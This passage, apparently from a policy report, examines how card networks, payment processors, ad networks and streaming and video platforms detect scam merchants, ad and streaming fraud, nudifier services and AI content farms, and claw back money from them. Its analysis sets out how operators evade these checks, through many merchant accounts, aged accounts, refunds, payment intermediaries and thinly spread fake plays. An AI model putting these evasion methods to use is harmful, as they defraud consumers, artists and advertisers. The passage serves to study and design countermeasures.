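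The operator can also keep its dispute count down by refunding customers who complain. Visa doesn't count disputes that the merchant settles through Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution service, although it still counts any fraud reports on the same payments. A shop that refunds the 5% of customers who complain most can still keep the money from the other 95%.

Mastercard has recently changed its approach to deal with these problems. Issuing banks can label a payment as "manipulation of cardholder," which means that the customer approved it but was tricked, and can add a subtype for purchase scams. Since July 24, 2026, such labels can trigger an investigation. According to Checkout.com's *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?*, a processor must investigate a merchant within 72 hours if any of these things happens:

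- The merchant has processed Mastercard payments for under six months, handles more than 500 a month, and has refunds and chargebacks on more than 5% of purchases over 30 days.
- The merchant is new in the same sense, and two issuing banks each report at least one payment as manipulation of the cardholder, or send chargebacks whose documents mention a scam.
- Any merchant's approval rate falls by half, or below 30%, over 72 hours in which it attempted more than 25 purchases.
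- Mastercard or a monitoring service warns the processor about the merchant.

If the processor concludes that the merchant is running a scam, it must immediately stop the merchant's Mastercard and Maestro payments and report the merchant to MATCH. Otherwise, it records its reasons and continues to monitor the merchant.

This Mastercard test is much more sensitive than Visa's. Two victims at two different banks can start an investigation, whereas Visa requires at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes. Mastercard also counts refunds, so refunding customers who complain is a less effective way to avoid scrutiny. At the $50 a sale and one problem in five payments assumed earlier, an operator could take $1 million a month through three Visa accounts without any of them being classed as excessive. Staying below Mastercard's 500-payment floor for new merchants would take at least 40 accounts, which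 multiplies the account cost K.

Operators can still get around the test because its strictest conditions apply only for the first six months. They can let an account age before using it, or break into an established merchant's account, which Mastercard says already happens. A processor that investigates by checking the website listed on the application will find the shell company's clean page. The investigation is likely to succeed only if it starts from victims' evidence of where they made their purchases.

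Mastercard is also selling tools to find scam merchants earlier. According to Hyman, in a pilot with one issuing bank, its new risk indicator flagged about 80% of the merchants the bank had identified as risky, many of them up to 90 days before the bank did. Catching them three months earlier would prevent a lot of losses. But the article gives no figure for how many honest merchants the tool flagged, and the 80% excludes any scam merchants the bank never noticed.

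Acquiring banks also risk larger fines than merchants do. If a bank processes illegal or "brand-damaging" sales, Mastercard can charge it $200,000 for each merchant, or $2,500 a day if the bank can prove the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. Mastercard can waive the whole fine if the bank finds and stops the sales first. If Mastercard finds them first and the bank stops them within two business days, the fine may fall to $50,000 for a bank that properly uses an approved monitoring service and to $150,000 for one that does not. These reductions give banks a reason to look for such sales, at least if Mastercard is likely to find what they miss.

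### What a processor must notice

Network rules are of little use if a processor helps its merchants get around them. The FTC accused the processor Nuvei of doing this in a complaint it announced, along with a settlement, on September 4, 2026. The case concerned tech-support scams, not AI, but the same rules apply to a processor that serves AI-built shops.

According to the *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026), Nuvei's written policies barred merchants with a history of excessive chargebacks, merchants whose real owners were hidden, and sellers of antivirus software that relied on inaccurate advertisements. The FTC alleged that Nuvei ignored these policies when that was profitable. Nuvei allegedly processed more than $30 million for Reimage, a tech-support scam, after receiving many complaints and after its underwriters had described the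 business as "very bad." It also allegedly helped Reimage avoid detection by banks and card networks.

Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million to consumers and to stop processing payments for merchants on Mastercard's high-risk list and for tech-support sellers that use telemarketing or pop-up advertisements. It must also follow strict rules for screening and monitoring merchants. In June 2025 another processor, Paddle, had agreed to pay $5 million in a similar case. The FTC has brought cases against processors for more than two decades, and it can sometimes reach foreign firms, as when it added a Latvian financial institution to one of these cases in 2019.

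The statement is more important than the payment because it explains when the FTC will hold a processor responsible. Ferguson and Meador reject making processors automatically liable for every dishonest merchant they serve. Some dishonest merchants will get past even a careful processor, and if each one led to a penalty, processors would refuse start-ups and other unproven businesses. The FTC must show that the processor knew about the merchant's unlawful conduct, should have known, or deliberately avoided finding out.

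Ferguson and Meador say they will treat a processor as knowing whatever it would have discovered by following the fraud checks that the card networks require. A low chargeback rate is not a defense if other facts pointed to fraud. The commissioners also list load balancing among the practices that the FTC has treated as unfair for a processor to assist.

This gives private network rules some legal force. If Mastercard requires an investigation after two banks report the same new merchant, a processor that ignores the reports will find it hard to argue that it could not have known. But this reading comes from two commissioners, and no court has tested it in this case because Nuvei settled. It also helps little when a processor makes every required check and the shell company passes.

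### Services that sell sexual deepfakes

"Nudifiers" are AI services that turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude or sexual image without that person's consent. The publication Indicator reports that they charge monthly subscriptions or sell coins that customers exchange for images. The customer is not deceived and usually gets what he ordered, so he has no reason to dispute the payment. Indicator also found that the most popular services seem to have a steady supply of repeat customers. The victim is the person in the picture, who can't request a chargeback because she didn't make the payment.

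A nudifier could therefore have almost no disputes and pass Visa's test every month. It would also not set off most of Mastercard's new triggers, because they rely on refunds, chargebacks and reports from banks whose customers feel cheated. An alert from a monitoring service that looks at what the merchant sells could still start an investigation.

The networks do have rules that forbid such services. In 2020 Visa and Mastercard cut ties with the pornography site Pornhub over allegations about its content, which Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* (2026) treats as the start of a wider role for payment firms in policing content. Under Mastercard's current rules for adult sites, a bank must register the merchant and certify that it meets several conditions. If users can upload or generate content, the site must:

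- require uploaders to have written consent from everyone shown, both to appear and to have the material distributed;
- require uploaders to verify the age and identity of everyone shown, and check the uploaders' own government identification;
- review all uploaded content before publication.

Any adult site must also resolve complaints within seven business days and let people request the removal of content that shows them. A service built to undress people in images without their knowledge cannot meet the consent condition. It can get card payments only by misdescribing itself, going through an intermediary, or finding a bank or processor that does not check. The rules also affect lawful businesses, and pressure from payment firms has led online stores to remove legal adult games.

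On August 22, 2025, state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple how they identify deepfake tools and content and withdraw payment services from them, and asked them to commit to doing more. The attorneys general complained that sellers' websites displayed the payment companies' logos. They wanted the companies to search for such sellers instead of waiting for reports, which is the right request when customers won't complain. The letter had 47 signatories, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025), but it carried no penalty.

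The letter welcomed action some payment companies had already taken. It cited a 404 Media report that a card processor had cut off Civitai, a website where people share AI image models and use them to make pictures, including pornography. Civitai operates under its own name, so a processor that objected to its content could easily identify the account to close.

Many nudifiers are harder for card networks to identify. In an investigation that the letter also cited, Indicator examined 85 nudifier websites. Some accepted card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. When a payment goes through an intermediary, the card network may see only a payment to a well-known company, much as it sees only the shell company behind a fake shop. If card payments fail, the sellers can take cryptocurrency instead.

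In October 2025, two months after the letter, ten of the top nudifiers had more than 10 million visits combined, up 4% from six months earlier, according to Indicator. The main website of Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Indicator attributes the steady traffic partly to the technology companies that continue to serve these sites.

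These numbers do not show that cutting off payments fails, because there is little evidence that payment companies had cut off most of these sites. Visits also include people who look without paying, so a site could lose half its income while its traffic grew. Repeated test purchases, like those researchers made from illegal pharmacies, would show which nudifiers can still take cards. No brand owner has a commercial reason to fund test purchases from nudifiers, so an attorney general's office or a victims' organization would probably have to pay for them.

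## Can platforms take back money earned from fake clicks and fake listeners?

A card chargeback starts with a cardholder's complaint, but when bots click on advertisements or play songs, no customer feels cheated, so the ad network or streaming service has to find the fraud itself. If it finds the fraud before paying out, it only has to adjust its books. After that, it can usually recover the money only from the same payee's later earnings, and a fraudster can stop earning there. Recovering more is up to prosecutors, who took years in the best-known cases.

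### How a clawback works

1. The ad network scores each click or view, using signals such as the visitor's internet address and the timing of the clicks. It ignores the most obvious bots immediately and charges nobody for them.
2. Over the following weeks it looks for patterns that only show up across many visits, and marks more of the publisher's earnings as invalid.
3. It subtracts those earnings from the publisher's balance.
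4. It credits the advertisers who paid for the clicks, and gives up its own commission on them.

Suppose advertisers pay $10,000 for clicks on a site in March. The network keeps $3,000 and credits the publisher with $7,000. In April, before paying the publisher, it finds that bots made 60% of the clicks. The publisher's balance falls by $4,200, the network gives up $1,800, and the advertisers get $6,000 back.

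Now suppose the network finds the bots in July, when it has already paid for March and the publisher's balance is $900. It can take the $900, but it is still $3,300 short. Suing a publisher in another country for $3,300 would cost more than that, so either the network covers the difference or the advertisers get a smaller refund. In general,

amount recovered ≤ the smaller of G and B + F

where G is the fraudulent income the network has identified, B the balance it still holds, and F the future earnings it can deduct from. An honest publisher who bought bad traffic by mistake will probably keep the account, so F is large and the network gets its money eventually. For a fraudster who abandons the account, F is zero. A longer payout delay raises B.

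### Methbot and 3ve

In late 2018, US prosecutors charged eight men over two large ad fraud operations, with counts including wire fraud and money laundering, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*.

The first, Methbot, ran from September 2014 to December 2016. Its operators made deals with ad networks to place advertisements on real websites. Instead, they loaded the advertisements on fake pages that imitated more than 5,000 real domains, using more than 1,900 servers rented in commercial data centers, according to the security news site MSSP Alert. At one point they controlled 700,000 internet addresses, which made the servers look like many separate readers. The scheme brought in about $7 million and ended after the security company White Ops exposed it and published the addresses so that ad buyers could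 block them.

Police in Bulgaria arrested the leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2018. A US jury convicted him in May 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493, according to the US Department of Justice. The amount ordered is a little over half of what the scheme took, and the order does not guarantee that the government will collect the money or that advertisers will get it.

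The second operation, 3ve, was larger. From December 2015 to October 2018, it used malware to take over 1.7 million computers and sent their traffic to websites its operators had set up. MSSP Alert puts the proceeds at $29 million. Because the visits came from ordinary household computers, blocking a list of data-center addresses would not have stopped them. Investigators, working with Google and White Ops, redirected 23 of 3ve's domains and obtained search warrants for 89 servers at 11 companies. Ad requests associated with 3ve almost disappeared within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. This cut off the income but did not return the $29 million.

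Ad networks could not have clawed back much of this money by the time they learned of the fraud. If they paid two months in arrears and the money came in steadily, they would still have held about 7% of Methbot's total when it ended after 28 months, and about 6% of 3ve's. But the $7 million and $29 million are what got past the networks' filters, so they exclude whatever the networks withheld along the way. The prosecutions show how poorly clawback works when detection fails for years, but not how well it usually works.

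### Lists of authorized sellers

Methbot could impersonate thousands of publishers because ad buyers had no easy way to check whether someone selling space on a newspaper's site had any connection to the newspaper. In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, published a fix called ads.txt. A publisher puts a public text file on its website. Each line lists an ad exchange, the account number of someone allowed to sell the publisher's space there, and whether that account belongs to the publisher or to a reseller.

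Before bidding, the buyer's software checks whether the account number in the offer is in the file on the site that the offer names. If a fraudster offers space on a newspaper's site from an account that isn't in the newspaper's file, the buyer doesn't bid. The fraudster can copy the newspaper's name and design but can't edit the file on its server. This form of payee verification targets the most profitable part of Methbot's method, which was charging a well-known publisher's prices for worthless pages.

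The protection depends on buyers checking the file and publishers keeping it accurate. A publisher that lists dozens of resellers it barely knows gives fraudsters more accounts to hide behind. The file also contains no information about the audience. Anyone who owns a website can post an accurate ads.txt file and then send bots to the site, and every site in a content farm such as Synthetic Echo could do the same.

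### What the economic models predict

In *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, Mungamuru and Weis (2008) modeled publishers, ad networks and advertisers. They concluded that ad networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively, even though the networks earn a commission on fake clicks as well as real ones.

A simple example (not theirs) shows one reason. Suppose a real click is worth $1 to an advertiser and 20 of every 100 clicks are fake. An advertiser who knows this will pay at most 80 cents a click, or $80 per 100. If the network removes the fakes, the advertiser will pay up to $1 for each of the remaining 80, which is also $80. The network's revenue stays the same, but honest publishers now share all of it and earn $1 a click instead of 80 cents. If a rival network doesn't filter, its honest publishers have a reason to switch. This holds only if advertisers can tell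 how much their clicks are worth. A shop that tracks sales can, but a company that pays for views to build its brand may not notice that a fifth of its viewers are machines.

*An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* models an ad network that chooses both how strict its fraud detection is and how much it pays publishers. As detection and fraud techniques both improve, the network has to be stricter and accept less traffic. Sometimes it also has to pay publishers more, even though higher pay makes fraud more rewarding.

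In an invented example, honest publishers leave the network unless they earn an average of 18 cents per real click, counting those the filter wrongly rejects. A fake click costs the fraudster 5 cents to produce.

| Filter | Fake clicks caught | Real clicks wrongly rejected | Pay needed per accepted click | Fraudster's average income per fake click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 2% | 18.4¢ | 5.5¢ |
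| Strict | 80% | 10% | 20.0¢ | 4.0¢ |
| Very strict | 88% | 15% | 21.2¢ | 2.5¢ |

Fraud is slightly profitable under the loose filter. The strict filter makes it unprofitable, but the network has to raise its pay to make up for the honest clicks the filter rejects. If better tools then cut the cost of a fake click to 3 cents, fraud is profitable again until the network switches to the very strict filter and raises its pay once more. Advertisers or the network have to fund that increase, so cheaper fake clicks cost honest businesses money even when filtering makes fraud unprofitable.

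The paper also finds that tougher laws against dishonest publishers may not reduce fraudulent traffic and may even lower the network's profit. One plausible explanation is that the law deters some fraudsters, the network then relaxes its filter, and the remaining fraudsters earn more. Both papers are theoretical, so they show how incentives could influence networks but not how strongly real networks respond.

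### Michael Smith's seven years

Smith ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). His fraud is a good test of clawback because a music distributor noticed it early. The distributor flagged his plays as abuse in March 2018 and warned him that October that it would pull his releases (Novaknown, 2026, *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid*). He called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy," and the royalties continued for another six years. Cooke reports that the prosecutor told the judge Smith also lied when streaming services asked about suspicious activity.

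So the main problem was the failure to hold his money once he was suspected, not a failure of detection. Denying the fraud was apparently enough for him to keep receiving most of it. The MLC eventually withheld royalties, but by then he had been collecting for years.

Smith agreed to return $8 million, which on paper is a full recovery and far better than the one in the Methbot case. But he told the court he hopes to work in audio production after prison to pay the money back. Paying it entirely out of earnings, at $100,000 a year, would take about 80 years.

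### Why honest artists pay for fake plays

When an ad network discovers fake clicks, it can refund the advertisers. Fake plays on a streaming service take money from everyone who shares the royalty pool, so there is no obvious party to refund. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide their pools in proportion to plays (the pro rata model), according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The French service Deezer puts 70% of its subscriber revenue into the royalty pool, according to The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026).

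A hypothetical service has the same 70% rule, €10 million a month from subscribers, and 1 billion real plays. A fraudster adds 50 million fake plays.

| | No fake plays | Fake plays missed | Fake plays removed before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty pool | €7,000,000 | €7,000,000 | €7,000,000 |
| Plays counted | 1,000 million | 1,050 million | 1,000 million |
| Payment per play | 0.70 cents | 0.67 cents | 0.70 cents |
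| Artist with 1 million plays | €7,000 | €6,667 | €7,000 |
| Fraudster | €0 | €333,333 | €0 |

The pool is the same size in every column, so the fraudster's €333,333 comes entirely from the other artists, each of whom loses just under 5%. Small losses like these added up to $8 million in Smith's scheme, which his lawyers argued had no real effect on any artist or songwriter.

The last column also shows why timing matters. If the service removes the fake plays before it divides the month's pool, everyone gets the right amount the first time. If it finds them a year later, it has to recover the money from the fraudster, recalculate an old month, and send €333 to one artist and a few cents to thousands of others.

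The pro rata model also explains why a fake listener earns much more than a subscription costs. Using the figures in Smith's 2017 email (636 plays a day at half a cent each), one bot would bring in about $95 a month, while an ordinary subscription costs around $10. If a service instead divided each subscriber's money among only the artists that subscriber played, a bot could never earn back its subscription fee. Fraudsters would then need stolen accounts or free trials to make a profit.

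### How many plays of AI music are fake

Deezer publishes the most detailed numbers, though it sells its AI detector to other companies, so it benefits when the problem looks large. In January 2025, 10% of the tracks uploaded each day were fully AI-generated. By January 2026 the share was about 39%, or 60,000 tracks a day. It peaked in June 2026 at more than 50%, or about 90,000 a day. The detector had found more than 42 million such tracks by August 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

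According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), fully AI-generated tracks get 1% to 3% of plays on the platform. In 2025, up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalog. Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays from its royalty calculation.

Together, these figures imply that fake plays of AI music were between 0.9% and 2.6% of all plays, or between a tenth and a third of the fake plays that Deezer caught. Fraudsters used bots to play ordinary music long before AI songs gave them a cheap way to hide, and many still do. Because most of the fake plays were of ordinary music, a service can take back most of the money earned from streaming fraud without knowing which songs are AI-generated.

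Apple Music reports a much lower rate of fraud than Deezer's 8%. It demonetized as many as 2 billion plays in 2025, under 0.5% of listening, according to the distributor RouteNote. Fraudsters may prefer Deezer, Deezer may catch more of them, or the companies may count differently. Neither figure includes fraud that the company missed, so a low rate may reflect weak detection rather than little fraud.

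### Charging the distributor

If a service only refuses to pay for the fake plays it detects, a fraudster who gets caught half the time still keeps the money from the other half. Some services now also charge penalties, which they collect from the distributor.

Spotify sends distributors a monthly report of confirmed artificial plays and withholds the royalties on them. It also charges the distributor for each track with a very high rate of artificial plays, according to Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*. Sepulchral Silence, a small distributor, puts the threshold at 90% of a track's plays in *Spotify and the penalties for Artificial Streaming*. The charge has been €10 per track per month since April 2024.

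Distributors pass the charge on to their clients. FUGA deducts it from the client's next royalty payment. TuneCore takes it from the artist's account balance or charges the payment card on file, so it can sometimes collect even when the artist has no balance. TuneCore also removes tracks with high percentages of fake plays, bars the artist from uploading them again, and may close the account.

This avoids much of the weakness in the earlier formula. A fraudster may disappear and leave nothing to deduct from, but a distributor with thousands of honest artists will still be owed royalties next month. The distributor is in much the same position as an acquiring bank whose merchant has vanished, and has the same reason to check customers before accepting them.

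A flat charge per track is also well suited to countering schemes like Smith's. His planned 661,440 plays a day, spread over 50,000 songs, come to about 400 plays a month for each song, worth around $2. If all of them were on Spotify and €10 is worth about $11.50, one charge would cancel more than five months' income from a song. Spotify would only have to flag about 15% of the songs to wipe out the earnings from the rest, before counting the cost of Smith's bots. But spreading the plays so thinly also makes each song hard to flag, and an operator who mixes in enough real plays can keep the share of fake ones under a 90% threshold.

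Apple charges a penalty that grows with the amount of fraud, in addition to refusing to pay for the fake plays. It introduced the penalty in 2022 at 5% to 25% and doubled it in early 2026 to 10% to 50%, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music doubles the penalty for fraudulent streaming*. A $1 million fraud could cost the offender the $1 million and another $500,000.

Suppose Apple catches a share d of a scheme's fake plays and charges a penalty rate f on them. For each dollar of fake royalties, the scheme then earns

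(1 − d) − f × d

which reaches zero when d = 1/(1 + f). With no penalty, Apple would have to catch every fake play to make the scheme worthless. At the old maximum of 25% it had to catch 80%, and at the new one it has to catch 67%. The cost of running bots lowers all of these thresholds further.

Apple said in 2023 that it had cut manipulation by 30%. Oliver Schusser, the executive in charge of Apple Music, credits the penalty, and the timing fits. But Apple counts only the manipulation it detects, so its count would also fall if fraudsters learned to avoid detection. An independent audit of a sample of plays from before and after the 2026 penalty increase would help distinguish between these explanations.

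### Real people, false material

All of these methods test whether a real person was there. Spotify defines an artificial stream as one that "doesn't reflect genuine user listening intent." Someone who plays a song because they wrongly believe a human sang it does intend to listen, so the play counts and the uploader gets paid. Similarly, when someone reads an invented news story on a content farm, the advertiser has reached a real reader, and the network has no invalid traffic to deduct.

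According to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Yet in a survey of eight countries, 74% of people who use streaming services thought they had none. The survey covered different people, and some of the new subscribers surely knew what they had saved. But in an earlier survey for Deezer, 97% of participants could not tell two AI songs from a human one, so many of the new subscribers probably did not know.

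Deezer now removes AI tracks that have been used for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. An AI track with a modest number of real listeners stays up under both rules and keeps earning. It also costs less to run than Smith's scheme because it needs no bots. Clawback works best against operators who have to fake their audience and whose money the platform still holds. As clawback improves, misleading real people becomes the better business for anyone with an endless supply of cheap songs or articles. To take that income away, platforms have to refuse to pay for the material itself, as YouTube has begun to do with AI music.

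## Does ending ad revenue and creator pay reduce deceptive mass-produced content?

Ending ad revenue can shrink operations that depend entirely on it. After American advertisers learned in 2023 how much they were spending on websites built only to carry ads, the share of money going to such sites fell by more than half in about a year. There is much less evidence on creator pay, the income that platforms share with the people who post there. YouTube, Meta and X have all tightened their rules on who may earn, but there seems to be no published count of deceptive material before and after the changes. Most of these rules also bar material for being repetitive or worthless, so they can miss deceptive material that is neither.

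### Demand Media and Google's Panda update

Content farms existed before generative AI. Demand Media, an American company, ran eHow, a library of how-to articles. It used search data to pick subjects that people looked up and advertisers would pay for, then paid freelancers about $15 an article. Google's search results brought in readers at no charge to the company. Google also placed many of the ads, and more than a quarter of Demand Media's revenue in the first nine months of 2010 came through Google.

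On February 24, 2011, Google changed its ranking formula to push down low-quality sites, an update later known as Panda. It noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of searches in the United States. Google also compared the results with the sites that users of a Chrome extension had blocked, data it had not used to design the change. Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites.

The first version largely spared eHow, but a wider one in April did not. Demand Media had gone public at $17 a share in January, and by the autumn its shares traded at less than half that price. Its revenue still rose from $253 million in 2010 to $325 million in 2011, partly because it also sold domain names. Revenue declined later and slowly. After several more ranking changes and the spin-off of its domain business, it fell from $172 million in 2014 to $126 million in 2015.

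The Panda update demoted articles in search results but did not remove Google's ads from them. The publisher lost readers but could still earn money from anyone who found a demoted article.

In March 2024 Google moved to demote mass-produced pages in its search results, whether people or AI made them. It later said that the results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal material. That figure is Google's own measure of what searchers see, and it doesn't show how many of the demoted sites closed.

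### Sites that buy their readers

Losing search traffic does little harm to "made for advertising" sites, as the trade calls them, because they buy their visitors, usually through cheap ads on social media or in the boxes of recommended stories under news articles. Clicking one of these ads leads to a slideshow crammed with more ads, and the site keeps the difference between what those earn and what the visitor cost. Because the visitors are real people, filters for invalid traffic mostly let them through.

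The *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), by the US trade body the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), examined $123 million that 21 companies had spent through automated ad auctions. Ad-only sites took 15% of the money and 21% of the ad views. Few of the companies had meant to pay for ads on these sites, but the average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, too many to realistically check.

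The invented figures below show why the two kinds of site respond to different controls. Each site has 100,000 visitors a month. The search-fed farm shows each visitor five ads and earns $2 per thousand ads shown. The ad-only site shows each visitor 40 ads, earns $1 per thousand, and pays 3 cents to attract each visitor.

| Monthly profit (invented) | Search-fed, human-written | Search-fed, AI-written | Ad-only, AI-written |
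|---|---|---|---|
| Content cost | $400 | $20 | $20 |
| Normal month | $600 | $980 | $980 |
| Search visitors fall by half | $100 | $480 | $980 |
| Ad prices fall by 30% | $300 | $680 | −$220 |

A ranking change like Panda nearly ruins the human-written farm but doesn't affect the ad-only site. A modest fall in ad prices does the reverse, because the ad-only site has a thin margin. The search-fed farm in the middle column spends almost nothing on writing, so it stays profitable under either control. Both together would still leave it $330 a month, so it would have to lose nearly all its readers or nearly all its ads before its owner gave up.

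After the ANA's report, several ad exchanges, including Magnite and PubMatic, said they would stop selling space on ad-only sites or take them out of their standard packages. In the ANA's 2024 follow-up, the sites' average share of spending fell to 6.2%. The median was 1.1%, so a few advertisers accounted for most of the remaining spending.

This is the best evidence that cutting off ad revenue works, but the two studies did not cover exactly the same companies, and companies that volunteer for such studies probably already watch their spending. The figures also describe large American advertisers, and a site they abandon can sell its ad space more cheaply to a less careful advertiser.

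Some of the supply also moved to a reputable publisher's domain. In 2024 the research firm Adalytics found that Forbes was running a separate web address where its articles appeared as slideshows packed with ads. An exclusion list of suspicious domains would have missed it because the domain belonged to Forbes. Forbes closed the address after journalists asked about it.

### AI-written news sites

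NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, started counting sites that publish mostly AI-written news with little human oversight and don't disclose this. It found 49 in May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. Part of the rise must come from NewsGuard getting better at finding them, and the count is weak evidence of how much money the sites make. Still, the number kept growing while large advertisers were pulling out of ad-only sites.

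In *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (2023), NewsGuard found 393 advertisements from 141 well-known brands on 55 content farms over about two months. Google had placed 356 of them, or about 91%, and the brands had almost certainly not chosen the pages. One site was publishing some 1,200 articles a day.

If that share is typical, Google is as much of a chokepoint for AI-written news as the Azerbaijani bank was for spam-advertised pills. But NewsGuard recorded only famous brands, which may use Google more than the advertisers who would replace them. These sites are also so cheap to run that they could survive on advertisers who pay less. Two years later, in 2025, DoubleVerify discovered the Synthetic Echo network of 200 sites, which suggests that operators still found enough ad buyers to justify running that many.

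### Which YouTube channels may earn

A channel earns a share of YouTube's advertising income only if it belongs to the YouTube Partner Program, which requires 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views of Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) in 90 days. These requirements make the account cost K in the earlier profit condition large. AI makes the videos cheaper to make but can't guarantee that anyone will watch them, so a channel that loses its place in the program loses months of work.

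Membership also depends on what the channel publishes. For years YouTube refused to pay for "repetitious" material. In July 2025 it renamed this "inauthentic content," which YouTube defined as mass-produced or repetitive videos, such as those made from a template with little variation. In July 2026 it split the rule into three parts, which YouTube describes as follows:

- **Generic or repetitive content.** Videos that feel interchangeable, such as slideshows with little commentary, or characters who meet the same situation with the same outcome every time.
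- **Unsatisfying or off-putting content.** Videos that depend on emotional manipulation or shock, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress. The examples include realistic images that trick viewers into believing in a celebrity's death or a natural disaster.
- **AI personas on sensitive topics.** Channels where an AI-generated character poses as a human expert and gives advice on health, law, money or politics.

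Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said the policy had not changed, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*. The old name had told creators too little about what put their income at risk. The rule applies whether a channel uses AI, ordinary computer graphics or neither, as Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* reports, so for the first two categories nobody has to prove that a machine made the videos.

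Reviewers judge the channel as a whole. Because they can't watch every video, they may focus on its main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, the videos that make up most of its viewing time, and its titles and descriptions. Viewers' complaints about single videos do not affect the decision, Halprin said. A channel that fails can reapply after 90 days. Until then, its videos can stay online if they meet YouTube's separate rules on what it will host.

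YouTube can also hold payments for up to 90 days while it investigates, and deduct earnings tied to a violation from a channel's unpaid balance. But demonetization doesn't stop income that comes from outside YouTube. For example, one South Korean channel with two billion views, which mostly shows cute pets defeating wild animals, has what looks like a commission-paying link to the online retailer Coupang in its profile.

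The category for AI personas depends on who appears to be speaking. An AI "doctor" can't earn money under it even if all its advice is correct, but the category doesn't cover a real person who reads out dangerous nonsense, and it may not cover an AI voice that never pretends to be an expert. This makes sense as a way to protect viewers, who trust a doctor more than a stranger, and it spares reviewers from checking medical facts. However, creators can get around the category by changing the presenter.

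### How Kapwing arrived at $117 million

The most widely quoted figure for what such channels earn comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. It counted 278 channels that post nothing but AI-generated video, with 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and earnings of about $117 million a year, according to Daily Dot's *Make it stop*. The method, set out in Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, was simple:

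1. Kapwing took the 100 top trending channels in each country from a tracking site, which made 15,000 channels.
2. Its staff went through them by hand and picked out those publishing "AI slop," meaning careless, low-quality material made with automatic tools to collect views or sway opinion.
3. For each one they looked up views, subscribers and estimated yearly income on Social Blade, a site that tracks channel statistics. Social Blade gives a range, and Kapwing used the midpoint.
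4. They added up the results, which were correct as of October 2025.

Social Blade doesn't have access to what YouTube pays channels. It estimates income by multiplying a channel's views by an assumed rate, usually $0.25 to $4 per thousand views, with a midpoint of $2.125. Kapwing's figures are consistent with that midpoint. The most-viewed channel on its list, Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, had 2.07 billion views, nearly all of them recent, and an estimated income of $4.25 million, which is $2.125 per thousand for 2 billion views.

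If the $117 million estimate comes from the midpoint of the range, the two ends give about $14 million and $220 million. Even the low end may be too high. Many of these channels publish Shorts, and creators commonly report earning a few cents per thousand Shorts views. At 5 cents, the monkey channel would earn $100,000 from 2 billion views, and all 278 channels together would earn under $3 million.

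Kapwing also assumed that every channel was earning, which it acknowledged it couldn't confirm. That could make its estimate too high, but it also looked only at channels near the top of each country's chart and left out sponsorships and sales commissions, which would make the estimate too low. The total doesn't measure deception either, because it includes videos that few viewers would mistake for real, such as those of a monkey in human clothes. The estimate is useful for showing which channels draw the largest audiences, but as a measure of income it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

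### The 16 channels

In January 2026, weeks after YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce low-quality AI content, Kapwing noticed that some of the largest channels on its list had disappeared. Net Influencer reports that the 16 missing channels had 4.7 billion views, 35 million subscribers and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. They accounted for 6% of the channels on Kapwing's list, about 7% of the views and 8% of the estimated income.

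YouTube told The Verge that, of the channels Kapwing flagged, it had removed 11 for breaking its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams and had suspended one from the Partner Program. The owners had renamed, hidden or deleted the rest, according to *YouTube's top AI slop channels are disappearing* (Roth, 2026), though many reports say YouTube removed 16 channels. Only one channel clearly lost its pay as a separate penalty, so this case, the best-known action against AI-made channels, can't show whether ending pay alone would have been enough.

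The list of missing channels can't show the effect on the platform either. Kapwing started with a list of successful channels and checked which had disappeared, not which new ones had replaced them, so the list could only get shorter. Tubefilter (2026), a trade publication, reported at the time that the genre remained prevalent on YouTube. Repeating Kapwing's October 2025 count with the same method would at least allow a before-and-after comparison.

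Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* describes a Google research paper on an automated system that finds groups of related channels. It puts the number of channels removed at 130,000 in six months. YouTube later reversed less than 1% of the removals, which suggests that few were mistakes but doesn't show how many operators opened new channels. Content is the smallest expense in starting a new channel, and the Partner Program's entry thresholds are probably what slows these operators down.

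A New York Times investigation into AI-generated children's videos with warped faces and garbled text also prompted a smaller round of enforcement. YouTube suspended five channels from the Partner Program, according to *YouTube strikes down channels after investigation into “bizarre” AI content for kids*. Journalists had already found and named these channels.

### False but not repetitive

Content farms that post the same video every day are the easiest to catch under YouTube's rule, but they are also the least likely to mislead anyone. Channels that mix fabricated and ordinary material are more troubling.

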